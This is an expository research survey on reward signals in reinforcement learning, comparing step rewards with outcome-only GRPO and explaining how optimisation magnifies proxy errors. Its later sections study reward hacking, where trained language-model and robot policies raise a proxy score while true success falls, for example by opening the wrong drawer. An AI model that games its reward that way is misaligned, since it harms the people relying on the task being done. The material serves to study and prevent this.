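All 1,668 runs belong to the matched-compute studies and cover six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Only the four Qwen models trained on the Monte Carlo reward. Within a study, runs with the same random seed shared their prompts and evaluation samples, so each seed gives a paired difference.

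Every method had the same budget of generated tokens, including the continuations it scored and then discarded. A rule fixed in advance set the budget at roughly the number of tokens that training with the four-continuation reward generates in 48 updates, or 12.25 million for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The team also timed each stage of training to compare methods at equal GPU-hours.

Before each study, the team wrote down its hypotheses, main comparisons and the margin within which it would call two methods equivalent. The plans are in the project's own repository, not a public registry, so the evidence for when they were written comes from file records. Of the 34 plan files, 27 were last changed before the first main run, and six of the other seven had only their comments changed after that. The plans don't cover the 1.5-point lead at equal updates or the 7.8-point deficit at equal training time, which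 both come from exploratory analyses.

### Testing the gradient before training

A developer can also judge a reward by the policy update it produces, which reflects training more directly than correlation does. Singh and colleagues measured two properties of that update.

*Alignment* isolates what a step reward adds to an outcome reward. The update of outcome-only GRPO is $\sum_g A_g q_g$, where $q_g$ is the sum of the log-probability gradients of all tokens in solution $g$. An update of this form can only give more or less weight to whole solutions. Let $d$ be the step reward's update and $h$ the gradient of expected accuracy, and let $d_\perp$ and $h_\perp$ be the parts of each that no reweighting of whole solutions can produce. To first order, a small step gains $\langle h_\perp,d_\perp\rangle$ from this new part. The test measures whether the two parts point the same way:

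$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\langle h_\perp,d_\perp\rangle}{\lVert h_\perp\rVert\,\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

An alignment of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. When $h$ was estimated from separately sampled solutions and continuations, the Monte Carlo reward had an average alignment of 0.84 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Shuffling its credits within each solution reduced the alignment to $-0.01$. A reward based on the ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of a reference model also had an alignment of $-0.01$. Giving tokens different credits is therefore not enough for a step reward to have high alignment.

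*Efficiency* also accounts for noise. If $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the objective can change, a step of size $\eta$ along a random update $u$ raises the objective by at least

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\langle u,h\rangle-\tfrac{L}{2}\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2$$

on average. Choosing the best $\eta$ gives $(\mathbb{E}\langle u,h\rangle)^2/(2L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2)$. Since $L$ is the same for every reward, the comparison needs only

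$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{(\mathbb{E}\langle u,h\rangle)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

On 96 batches from the starting policy, the Monte Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient per update as the outcome reward, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token.

### A high weight ruined training while the alignment stayed high

In the equal-iteration study, outcome-only GRPO raised accuracy by 5.6 points, and the Monte Carlo reward showed no gain over it. With a weight $\alpha$ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, the two were equivalent within 3 points over 14 paired seeds, which doesn't rule out a small benefit or harm. With a weight of 5, the Monte Carlo reward lost 12.4 points over eight seeds.

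The alignment test did not detect this loss. In checkpoints taken every four updates, the high-weight reward's alignment stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Solution length stayed within 1% of that in the low-weight runs, so the policy wasn't padding its answers. But the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose from 0.21 to 0.58, compared with a rise from 0.18 to 0.20 in the low-weight runs. Its KL divergence from the starting policy was also about 30 times as large as in those runs.

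Singh and colleagues conclude that the loss didn't come from the reward pointing the wrong way. They say only that the higher entropy and KL divergence are "consistent with" over-optimisation. That caution is justified, because the experiment shows that a high weight does damage but not how. The runs used Adam and clipped large gradients, so a weight of 5 didn't simply make each update five times as large. The higher weight also let the step credits outweigh the outcome credit. Separating these effects would require a control run that moves the policy equally far with different credits.

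The high alignment is also weaker evidence than it looks. The reference gradient came from different continuations but used the same kind of labels, the same way of dividing solutions and the same answer checker, so an alignment near 1 may show little more than agreement between two sets of continuations. The reference gradient was also for accuracy on sampled answers, whereas the study measured accuracy when the policy always picked the most likely next token.

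The 1.5-point lead at equal updates came from five seeds under the matched-compute recipe, and twelve new seeds gave a lead of 1.0 points. Both leads are consistent with the equal-iteration result, because differences this small could have gone undetected within its 3-point margin.

### What the continuations cost

Under the matched-compute recipe, continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated in training with the four-continuation reward. The budget therefore allowed 50 updates, compared with 584 for outcome-only GRPO, and the Monte Carlo reward finished 14.3 points behind. On the three Qwen3 models, with three seeds each, it was 8 to 10 points behind.

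The gap was smaller when measured by training time. Continuations take less time per token because an inference engine generates them in large batches and the policy never trains on them. The Monte Carlo runs used up their tokens in 0.14 hours on an H200 GPU, while outcome-only GRPO took 0.43 hours. When both methods were stopped at 0.14 hours, outcome-only GRPO was still 7.8 points ahead.

More accurate labels would not have closed the gap. Singh and colleagues varied the number of continuations per cut and compared each version with outcome-only GRPO over twelve seeds. The correlations in the table below follow from the variance and error given earlier. The efficiencies come from a second measurement and are relative to outcome-only GRPO, which is set to 1.

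| Continuations per cut | Correlation with true values | Efficiency per update | Efficiency per token | Points at equal updates | Points at equal tokens | Points at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.45 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 0.27 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.15 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 0.08 | not trained | not trained | not trained |
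| 16 | 0.98 | 1.69 | 0.04 | not trained | not trained | not trained |

Increasing the number of continuations from one to sixteen raises the correlation with the reference values from 0.81 to 0.98, but it raises efficiency per update by only 9%. At four continuations, random error in the labels contributes only about 4% of the update's average squared size, so even perfect labels could hardly raise efficiency per update above 1.7 times that of outcome-only GRPO. Each update with four continuations uses about eleven times as many tokens as an outcome-only update.

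Compute per update is therefore the best-supported explanation for the matched-compute results. Using more continuations greatly increased the compute each update needed but barely changed the update's quality, and accuracy fell as compute per update rose. For a fixed token budget, ranking the three trained versions by their correlation with true values would have put them in the reverse order of their accuracy.

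The size of the deficit depends on the set-up. The limit of 380 tokens per solution cut off 73% of the starting policy's attempts, so every run partly learned to finish within the limit. In a preregistered study with a limit of 768 tokens, the four-continuation reward trailed outcome-only GRPO by 6.6 points at equal tokens. The study also compared the methods at equal time, giving each at least as much training time as outcome-only GRPO needed to use up its budget. The four-continuation reward still trailed by 3.3 points. The one-continuation version trailed by 1.1, but its interval ran from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead, so it may have been just as good.

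A *critic* predicts each value from the policy's internal activations, without using continuations. Its squared error was 0.057, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 with the true values if its predictions are well calibrated. When the credit was the change in predicted value, the policy trained with the critic finished 0.4 points behind outcome-only GRPO at equal tokens over 24 seeds, with an interval from 1.2 behind to 0.3 ahead. That policy was about 14 points more accurate than the one trained with Monte Carlo labels, even though the critic agreed far less well with the true values. Fitting the critic lengthened training by about a quarter, and at equal time the policy was 1.2 points behind outcome-only GRPO.

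An existing process reward model doesn't need continuations during training either. But in a three-seed pilot, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's step scores as rewards cut accuracy to 4%, with or without the outcome reward. Using the same model's scores as a baseline that depended only on the state did no measurable harm.

### From one step to a training run

Singh and colleagues also used efficiency to predict accuracy, assuming that a reward half as efficient per token would need twice as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. For one, two and four continuations, they predicted 35.9%, 31.9% and 27.5% at the end of the budget. The actual results were 34.3%, 29.9% and 26.3%, so the predicted order was right and each estimate was one to two points too high.

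An error of that size matters when the expected gain is equally small. The method predicted average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points for two ways of using the critic, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. A likely reason is that efficiency describes a single plain gradient step of ideal size from the starting policy, while training takes many Adam steps at a fixed learning rate and the policy changes along the way. This difference follows from the definition of efficiency, but the experiments don't show how much of the error it causes.

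The tokens and time that a step reward uses could also go towards other improvements. Choosing problems that the policy would solve about half the time raised accuracy at equal tokens by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 on Qwen3-0.6B. But on Qwen3-0.6B, simply doubling the learning rate of outcome-only GRPO gained 1.9 points. A gain of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a step reward helps, unless the developer has also tuned the baseline's learning rate.

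### Why VinePPO reported a gain

VinePPO, a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, also computes credits from Monte Carlo values, using nine continuations at every reasoning step. According to Singh and colleagues, it outperformed GRPO and RLOO, and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the elapsed time, including the time spent generating the continuations.

Differences in training recipe may explain part of the disagreement. Like PPO, VinePPO takes several optimiser steps on each batch, so it gets more updates from each set of continuations. Singh and colleagues tried this in a pilot with three seeds, using their own variant of VinePPO with four continuations at fixed positions. The table gives accuracy at equal tokens and the training time on an H200 GPU.

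| Credit | One step per batch | Four steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 40.8% in 0.42 hours | 34.9% in 0.82 hours |
| VinePPO-style | 25.8% in 0.14 hours | 33.7% in 0.17 hours |

With four steps per batch, the VinePPO-style method came within about a point of the outcome reward in a fifth of the time. This resembles VinePPO's reported advantage over PPO. But the outcome reward did much better with one step per batch, so a step reward can look efficient just because the training recipe makes the outcome reward perform worse.

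The pilot is inconclusive because it left out VinePPO's KL penalty and preliminary fine-tuning on the task. This explanation also may not account for VinePPO's reported win over GRPO. In the later study with 768-token solutions, the VinePPO-style variant scored 1.1 points lower than outcome-only GRPO at equal training time.

Model size alone is unlikely to explain the poor training. No step-reward configuration beat the outcome reward's average gain in 43 runs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, though the recipes were not matched for compute. The only positive results outside the main model came from pilots on Phi-4, each with a single seed.

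### Step labels from outside the policy

Labels that don't come from the policy's own continuations can change the direction of the expected update, as a separate prover's advantages do. They may also take much less compute to produce. Two papers from 2026 report gains with such labels.

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter reward model for agents that analyse data by writing code. When they used three existing process reward models to choose among an agent's answers, none did better than a majority vote. These models missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent reported drawing a buffer zone on a map and its code ran without an error message, but the zone wasn't there. The models also penalised useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning from the error message.

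DataPRM can run code to inspect intermediate results, and it gives a separate grade to errors the agent can correct. Its training set has over 7,000 examples with step labels from an annotation process that draws on expert knowledge. Agents trained with it reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, which Qiu and colleagues describe as substantial gains over outcome rewards. The result shows that accurate step labels can help on tasks where a wrong step often looks successful. But a reward model that runs its own checks uses extra tokens and time, so comparing methods at the same number of updates would overstate its advantage.

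Computation is less of a concern in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), which takes its step labels from the Lean proof checker. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. Lean has to check the finished proof anyway, and its report already shows where the first error occurs, so labeling the steps adds almost no computation. The labels record whether a tactic is valid rather than estimate its value. A valid tactic counts as correct even if it leads to a dead end, so the labels could correlate weakly with Monte Carlo values and still be accurate.

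In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score $-0.05$, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score $-0.1$. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average success rate from each score and add the result to the credit of the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

This method scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than outcome-only GRPO on two 7-billion-parameter models and two benchmarks, with 32 or 64 attempts per problem. The reported standard deviations are as large as 1 point, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any single gain. In Li and Shi's Lean experiment, which used a different progress reward, learning was faster but final success was about the same.

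It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which step failed. Kim and Yun tried giving every tactic in a failed proof the same score, so that the extra credit depended only on whether the proof succeeded. With 32 attempts per problem, the results for one of the models were:

| Training signal | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 55.7% | 17.4% |
| Same score for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7% | 17.6% |
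| Lower scores from the first error onwards | 57.1% | 18.6% |

On MiniF2F, giving the first token of each tactic extra credit for the outcome was enough to produce the whole gain. On ProofNet, nearly all of the gain came from locating the error, but the gain was only one point.

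## How optimisation magnifies errors that a correlation averages away

A correlation weights a reward signal's errors by how often they occur among the labelled outputs, but training changes how often they occur in the policy's outputs. If the signal scores a rare kind of bad output too highly, the policy learns to produce more of it, and an error that barely lowered the correlation can end up determining what the policy does.

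### The policy that KL-penalised training aims for

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. To find the best policy, define

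$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. The optimum is therefore $\pi_\beta$, which multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. An extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 7 at $\beta=0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

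Real training only approaches this optimum, because it takes a limited number of steps and changes all the probabilities through shared weights. Stopping early has roughly the same effect as a larger $\beta$.

### A correlation of 0.99 that ends in failure

Suppose the reward equals the true value for 99.9% of a policy's outputs, half of which are worth 1 and half 0. The remaining 0.1% are worth 0 but receive a reward of 2. The Pearson correlation between reward and true value is 0.99. A random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the overscored ones, in which case the measured correlation is 1.

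The formula for $\pi_\beta$ gives the policy at each penalty strength:

| $\beta$ | True value | Share of overscored outputs | Average reward | Correlation on this policy's outputs | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 0.32 | 0.92 | 4.2% | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 23% | 1.22 | −0.94 | 1.54 |
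| 0.1 | 0.02 | 98% | 1.98 | −1.00 | 6.66 |

At first, training mostly replaces wrong ordinary outputs with correct ones, so the true value rises. The overscored outputs multiply faster than the correct ones from the beginning, but they are too rare to matter. Once few wrong ordinary outputs are left, the overscored outputs can only become more common at the expense of the correct ones. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.16, the policy is worse than before training, even though the average reward rises throughout.

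The correlation column explains where the turning point is. Differentiating $\log\pi_\beta(y)$ with respect to $1/\beta$ gives $R(y)$ minus its average, and hence

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[R^*]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(R^*,R)$$

As the penalty weakens, the true value rises for exactly as long as the reward correlates positively with it *on the current policy's outputs*. The 0.99 correlation is for the starting policy's outputs, so it only guarantees that the first small step is an improvement. To measure the correlation after that, a developer would need new labels for the policy's later outputs.

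### When a proxy can mislead at all

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward signal in ways that don't serve the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that $\pi$ has the higher expected reward under one function and $\pi'$ has the higher expected reward under the other. If no such policies exist, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

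In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because omitting the kitchen lowers the total by at most one point, which is never enough to reverse a ranking. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

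The first proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, and another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, at 0.5 to 0.4, but the second policy's true reward is higher, at 1.4 to 0.5.

Almost every proxy fails in this way. A policy's expected reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two reward functions aren't proportional in their effect on that sum, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the exact theorem, which assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning that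 it includes some policy together with every slight variation on it. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither is constant on it, they must rank all its policies identically.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always a useful unhackable proxy, meaning one that isn't constant and doesn't just reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-constant reward functions rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse. But a policy with freely adjustable probabilities isn't limited to a finite set, so the negative theorem is the relevant one for most training.

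That makes hackability a poor way to choose between reward signals. The term applies to a signal with one tiny error as much as to a useless one. It only requires that there is a pair of policies that the signal ranks in the wrong order, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative, and suggest studying when hackable proxies are safe under limited optimisation.

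### A definition based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also objects that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too strict, and adds two requirements. The proxy must have been reasonable before training, since nobody would call it hacking when training on an obviously bad reward fails. The true reward must also fall below some threshold, because a policy can fall short of the optimum without hacking. The paper therefore defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and defines hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward is lower than the reference policy's.

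With the starting policy as the reference, the worked example counts as hacking at $\beta=0.1$ but not at $\beta=0.2$. At 0.2, the policy is still better than it was at the start, even though nearly a quarter of its outputs are overscored failures.

The paper also links correlation to the safety of optimisation through a bound, which has a short derivation when a policy produces single outputs. Measure rewards and true values in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation there. The reward then equals $\rho$ times the true value plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$, where

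$$\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1$$

is the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of distance from the starting policy. The rest of the gain in reward must come from the true value, so

$$\text{gain in true value}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{gain in reward}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

At $\beta=0.5$ in the example, $\chi^2$ is 0.71 and the bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.84, while the actual value is 0.87. At $\beta=0.1$, $\chi^2$ is about 955, and both the guaranteed minimum and the actual value drop to 0.02. A correlation of 0.99 leaves only 1.6% of the reward's variance unexplained, but that is enough to cause this drop when the policy has moved almost entirely to outputs that used to make up one in a thousand.

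The KL divergence grows by a factor of 19 between the two settings, and the chi-squared divergence by a factor of more than 1,300. Chi-squared is much more sensitive to a policy that concentrates on formerly rare outputs, and *Correlated Proxies* proposes it as the penalty in place of KL. The bound also shows that a developer would have to report how far the policy will move for a correlation to be informative.

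### Low average error and heavy tails

A low prediction error has the same weakness as a high correlation. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low average error on the reward model's data guarantees low *regret*, the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best achievable true value. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret, even with penalties for moving away from the starting policy.

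The worked example has an average absolute error of only 0.002, yet a policy that maximises the reward writes only overscored outputs and has the largest possible regret, 1. In general, the regret of such a policy is at most twice the largest error on any output. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 therefore requires every error to be at most 0.05. If some outputs have a probability of 0.001, the average error must be below 0.00005 to ensure this, which is 40 times lower than in the example. Most long texts have probabilities far below one in a billion, so no realistic test error could provide such a guarantee.

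*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where a KL penalty gives no protection either. Whether this happens depends on the *tail* of the errors, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the chance that an output's score exceeds $T$ is $T^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail but thin enough for a correlation to exist. A policy can then write outputs that score above a million with probability 0.001, and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average reward by at least about 1,000 but adds only 0.03 to the KL divergence. If the tail were light, with a chance of $e^{-T}$ of exceeding $T$, the same change would add nearly 1,000 to the KL divergence.

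Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors let some policies gain unlimited reward without being any more useful than the starting policy. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty improves the policy. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, which is somewhat reassuring. But the policy in the worked example fails even though no score exceeds 2, which makes the tail as light as possible. Its errors aren't independent of quality, because only bad outputs are overscored.

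### The rise and fall of the true reward

Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2022 with the gold and proxy reward models described in the first section. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold score with

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

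where $a$ describes how useful the proxy is at first and $b$ how quickly its errors take over. The peaks are at $d=a/(2b)$ and $d=e^{a/b-1}$ respectively. Larger proxies reached higher peaks. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early.

Both formulas were fitted to data from particular models, not derived from a theory. The true value in the worked example follows the same kind of curve, although the example wasn't designed to produce one. According to Skalse and colleagues, two earlier studies found that the true reward sometimes collapsed suddenly, rather than declining gradually, while the proxy continued to rise. In one of them, Alexander Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

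These curves suggest measuring the true objective during training and stopping when it begins to fall. Later work on robots has shown that this safeguard can fail, because a policy's success rate can still be rising while it learns to exploit a reward model.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on learned visual rewards and used the simulator's records to see what the robots did. Its main reward model was Robometer, one of the video-scoring models compared earlier, and the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the robot had succeeded. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) had already tested the model on videos from scenes that no model in the comparison had trained on. On successful attempts, its progress scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the order of the frames,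 and it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts better than the alternatives did. Using it as the reward on a real robot raised success on one task from 20% to 85%.

Luo and colleagues' first task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt is a *wrong-object failure* if it leaves the task undone but pulls the upper drawer, which is already partly open, more than 20 mm further. Before training, 17.2% of the policy's 512 attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. In most other failures, the policy made little progress with any drawer.

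The table gives the changes in percentage points after training with PPO. The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points either side.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Task completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have considered all four runs an improvement. If success is the true reward, training on Robometer also isn't reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because success rose. But the policy became nearly as likely to open the wrong drawer as the right one, and on real equipment, opening the wrong drawer could be worse than doing nothing.

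Across eight training runs for each reward, training on Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than training on task completion. The reward is the most likely cause of this difference, because both sets of policies shared the same starting point, optimiser and budget, and ended up at nearly the same KL divergence from that starting point. The result also held when the 20 mm threshold was varied from 5 to 40 mm.

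### Why the accuracy check missed it

Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which Robometer scored the success higher, with ties counting half. Its AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the failures were limited to those involving the wrong object.

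The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. Hence

$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914=0.850$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In a second study, which started from a different policy, wrong-object failures did outscore successes more often than not. Over nearly 21,000 attempts from before, during and after training, the AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, worse than guessing, while the overall AUROC was 0.813.

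When only the instruction was changed, to "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. When it was changed to opening the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for attempts that had opened the top one. Robometer recognised that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. Its training included videos paired with instructions for other tasks, which should have taught it to tell tasks apart. Luo and colleagues suggest adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

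### Which outcomes grow

The reweighting formula also applies to kinds of outcome. If a share $p_0(c)$ of the starting policy's attempts belong to kind $c$, their share at the optimum is

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{R/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{R/\beta}]}$$

Under weak optimisation, when $\beta$ is large, the logarithm of this share changes with $1/\beta$ at the rate

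$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if another outcome scores higher. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures were both far above the overall average, and both became more common, mainly replacing attempts that had achieved nothing.

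Strong optimisation favours whichever outcome has the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues tested this with a policy limited to choosing among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each of which made the robot behave somewhat differently. In one run, training on Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and cut successes from 12 to 4. Training on task completion instead raised successes to 54, so the policy could have learned to succeed. The drop in successes under Robometer is the familiar decline in the true objective, and the same formula explains both this decline and the earlier phase in which both outcomes become more frequent.

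For the fully trainable drawer policies, the formula predicted the direction of changes better than their size. Reweighting the starting policy's attempts to match the observed rise in Robometer's score predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 across the eight training runs. For one of the other rewards, the predicted rise in success was 27.7 points, but the actual rise was 15.5. Reweighting can only change how often the policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

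### A prediction made before training

In a second, harder test of the rule, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy in place of the target, and the comparison that mattered was between the scores for those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy.

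Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks when a near-red decoy was in the second position, but not when the two cubes were swapped. With the decoy in the second position, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, they fell from 18% to 0% and success rose to 88%. A third arrangement kept the target in the first position but alternated the near-red decoy with a blue one, which Robometer scored very low. Because the policy chose the same position whichever decoy was present, the researchers expected the low scores for blue decoys to steer it away from the second position. Decoy stacks again fell to 0%.

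These results are strong because the researchers fixed each prediction before the relevant training runs and the effects were large. But applying the rule takes some judgement. In the swapped arrangement, decoy stacks averaged about 0.52, well above the 0.34 for all attempts, so comparing them with all attempts, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase. Finding the right comparison required knowing that the policy chose by position.

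The check takes 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and someone has to label which attempts are wrong-object failures. Its predictions were right in all nine studies of fully trainable policies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In the drawer runs with the restricted policy and Robometer, the later change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the difference between those failures' average score and the overall average, and 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. But the check only covers kinds of failure that the developer has thought to label.

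### The physical robot and the repair

Luo and colleagues ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on repaired Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than those trained on task completion, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The rise in their success rate is less certain because its interval includes zero.

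The repair removes the credit that an attempt earns by moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the computer returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the images again, so the wrong drawer looks untouched. Robometer then scores the new images. On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the rule no longer predicted that these failures would increase.

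Training on the repaired reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on task completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the second rendering didn't cause the improvement.

A simpler repair gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, but it cut drawer successes from 88 to 25 of 512. Nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer, so they lost their reward. Optimising less wasn't a solution either, because wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint.

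The full repair needs a simulator that can reset objects, and it corrects only errors involving objects the instruction doesn't name. A robot that damages the named drawer while opening it would still get full credit. The evidence comes from only two tasks, though it covers several starting policies and two reward models.

### High reward without success

In another robot experiment, the reward and the true objective came apart almost completely. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, propose a reward based on whether the scene is changing in the right way, instead of how advanced it looks. From recent images and the instruction, a model trained only on successful demonstrations predicts how the scene's internal representation should change over the next half second. With $u$ as the actual change and $v$ as the predicted one, the core of the reward is

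$$\cos(u,v)\cdot e^{-\left|\log(\lVert u\rVert/\lVert v\rVert)\right|}$$

The first factor is negative if the change goes in the wrong direction. The second is below 1 if the change is too small, as when the robot is stuck, or too large, as when it drops something. A further penalty applies when the size is wrong. A wrong movement that leaves an object near its goal can therefore score badly, although a measure of progress would score it highly.

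Zhang and colleagues compared their reward, Dream2Reward, with Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that estimates progress, by training policies from scratch on two simulated tasks with five random seeds each. Policies trained on Dream2Reward came close to full success on both tasks, and those trained on Robo-Dopamine solved neither. On the task of closing a microwave, the 20% of checkpoints with the highest model reward had a true success rate of 100% for Dream2Reward and 0.5% for Robo-Dopamine. Over the last quarter of training, the average reward, rescaled from 0 to 1, differed from the success rate by 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine.

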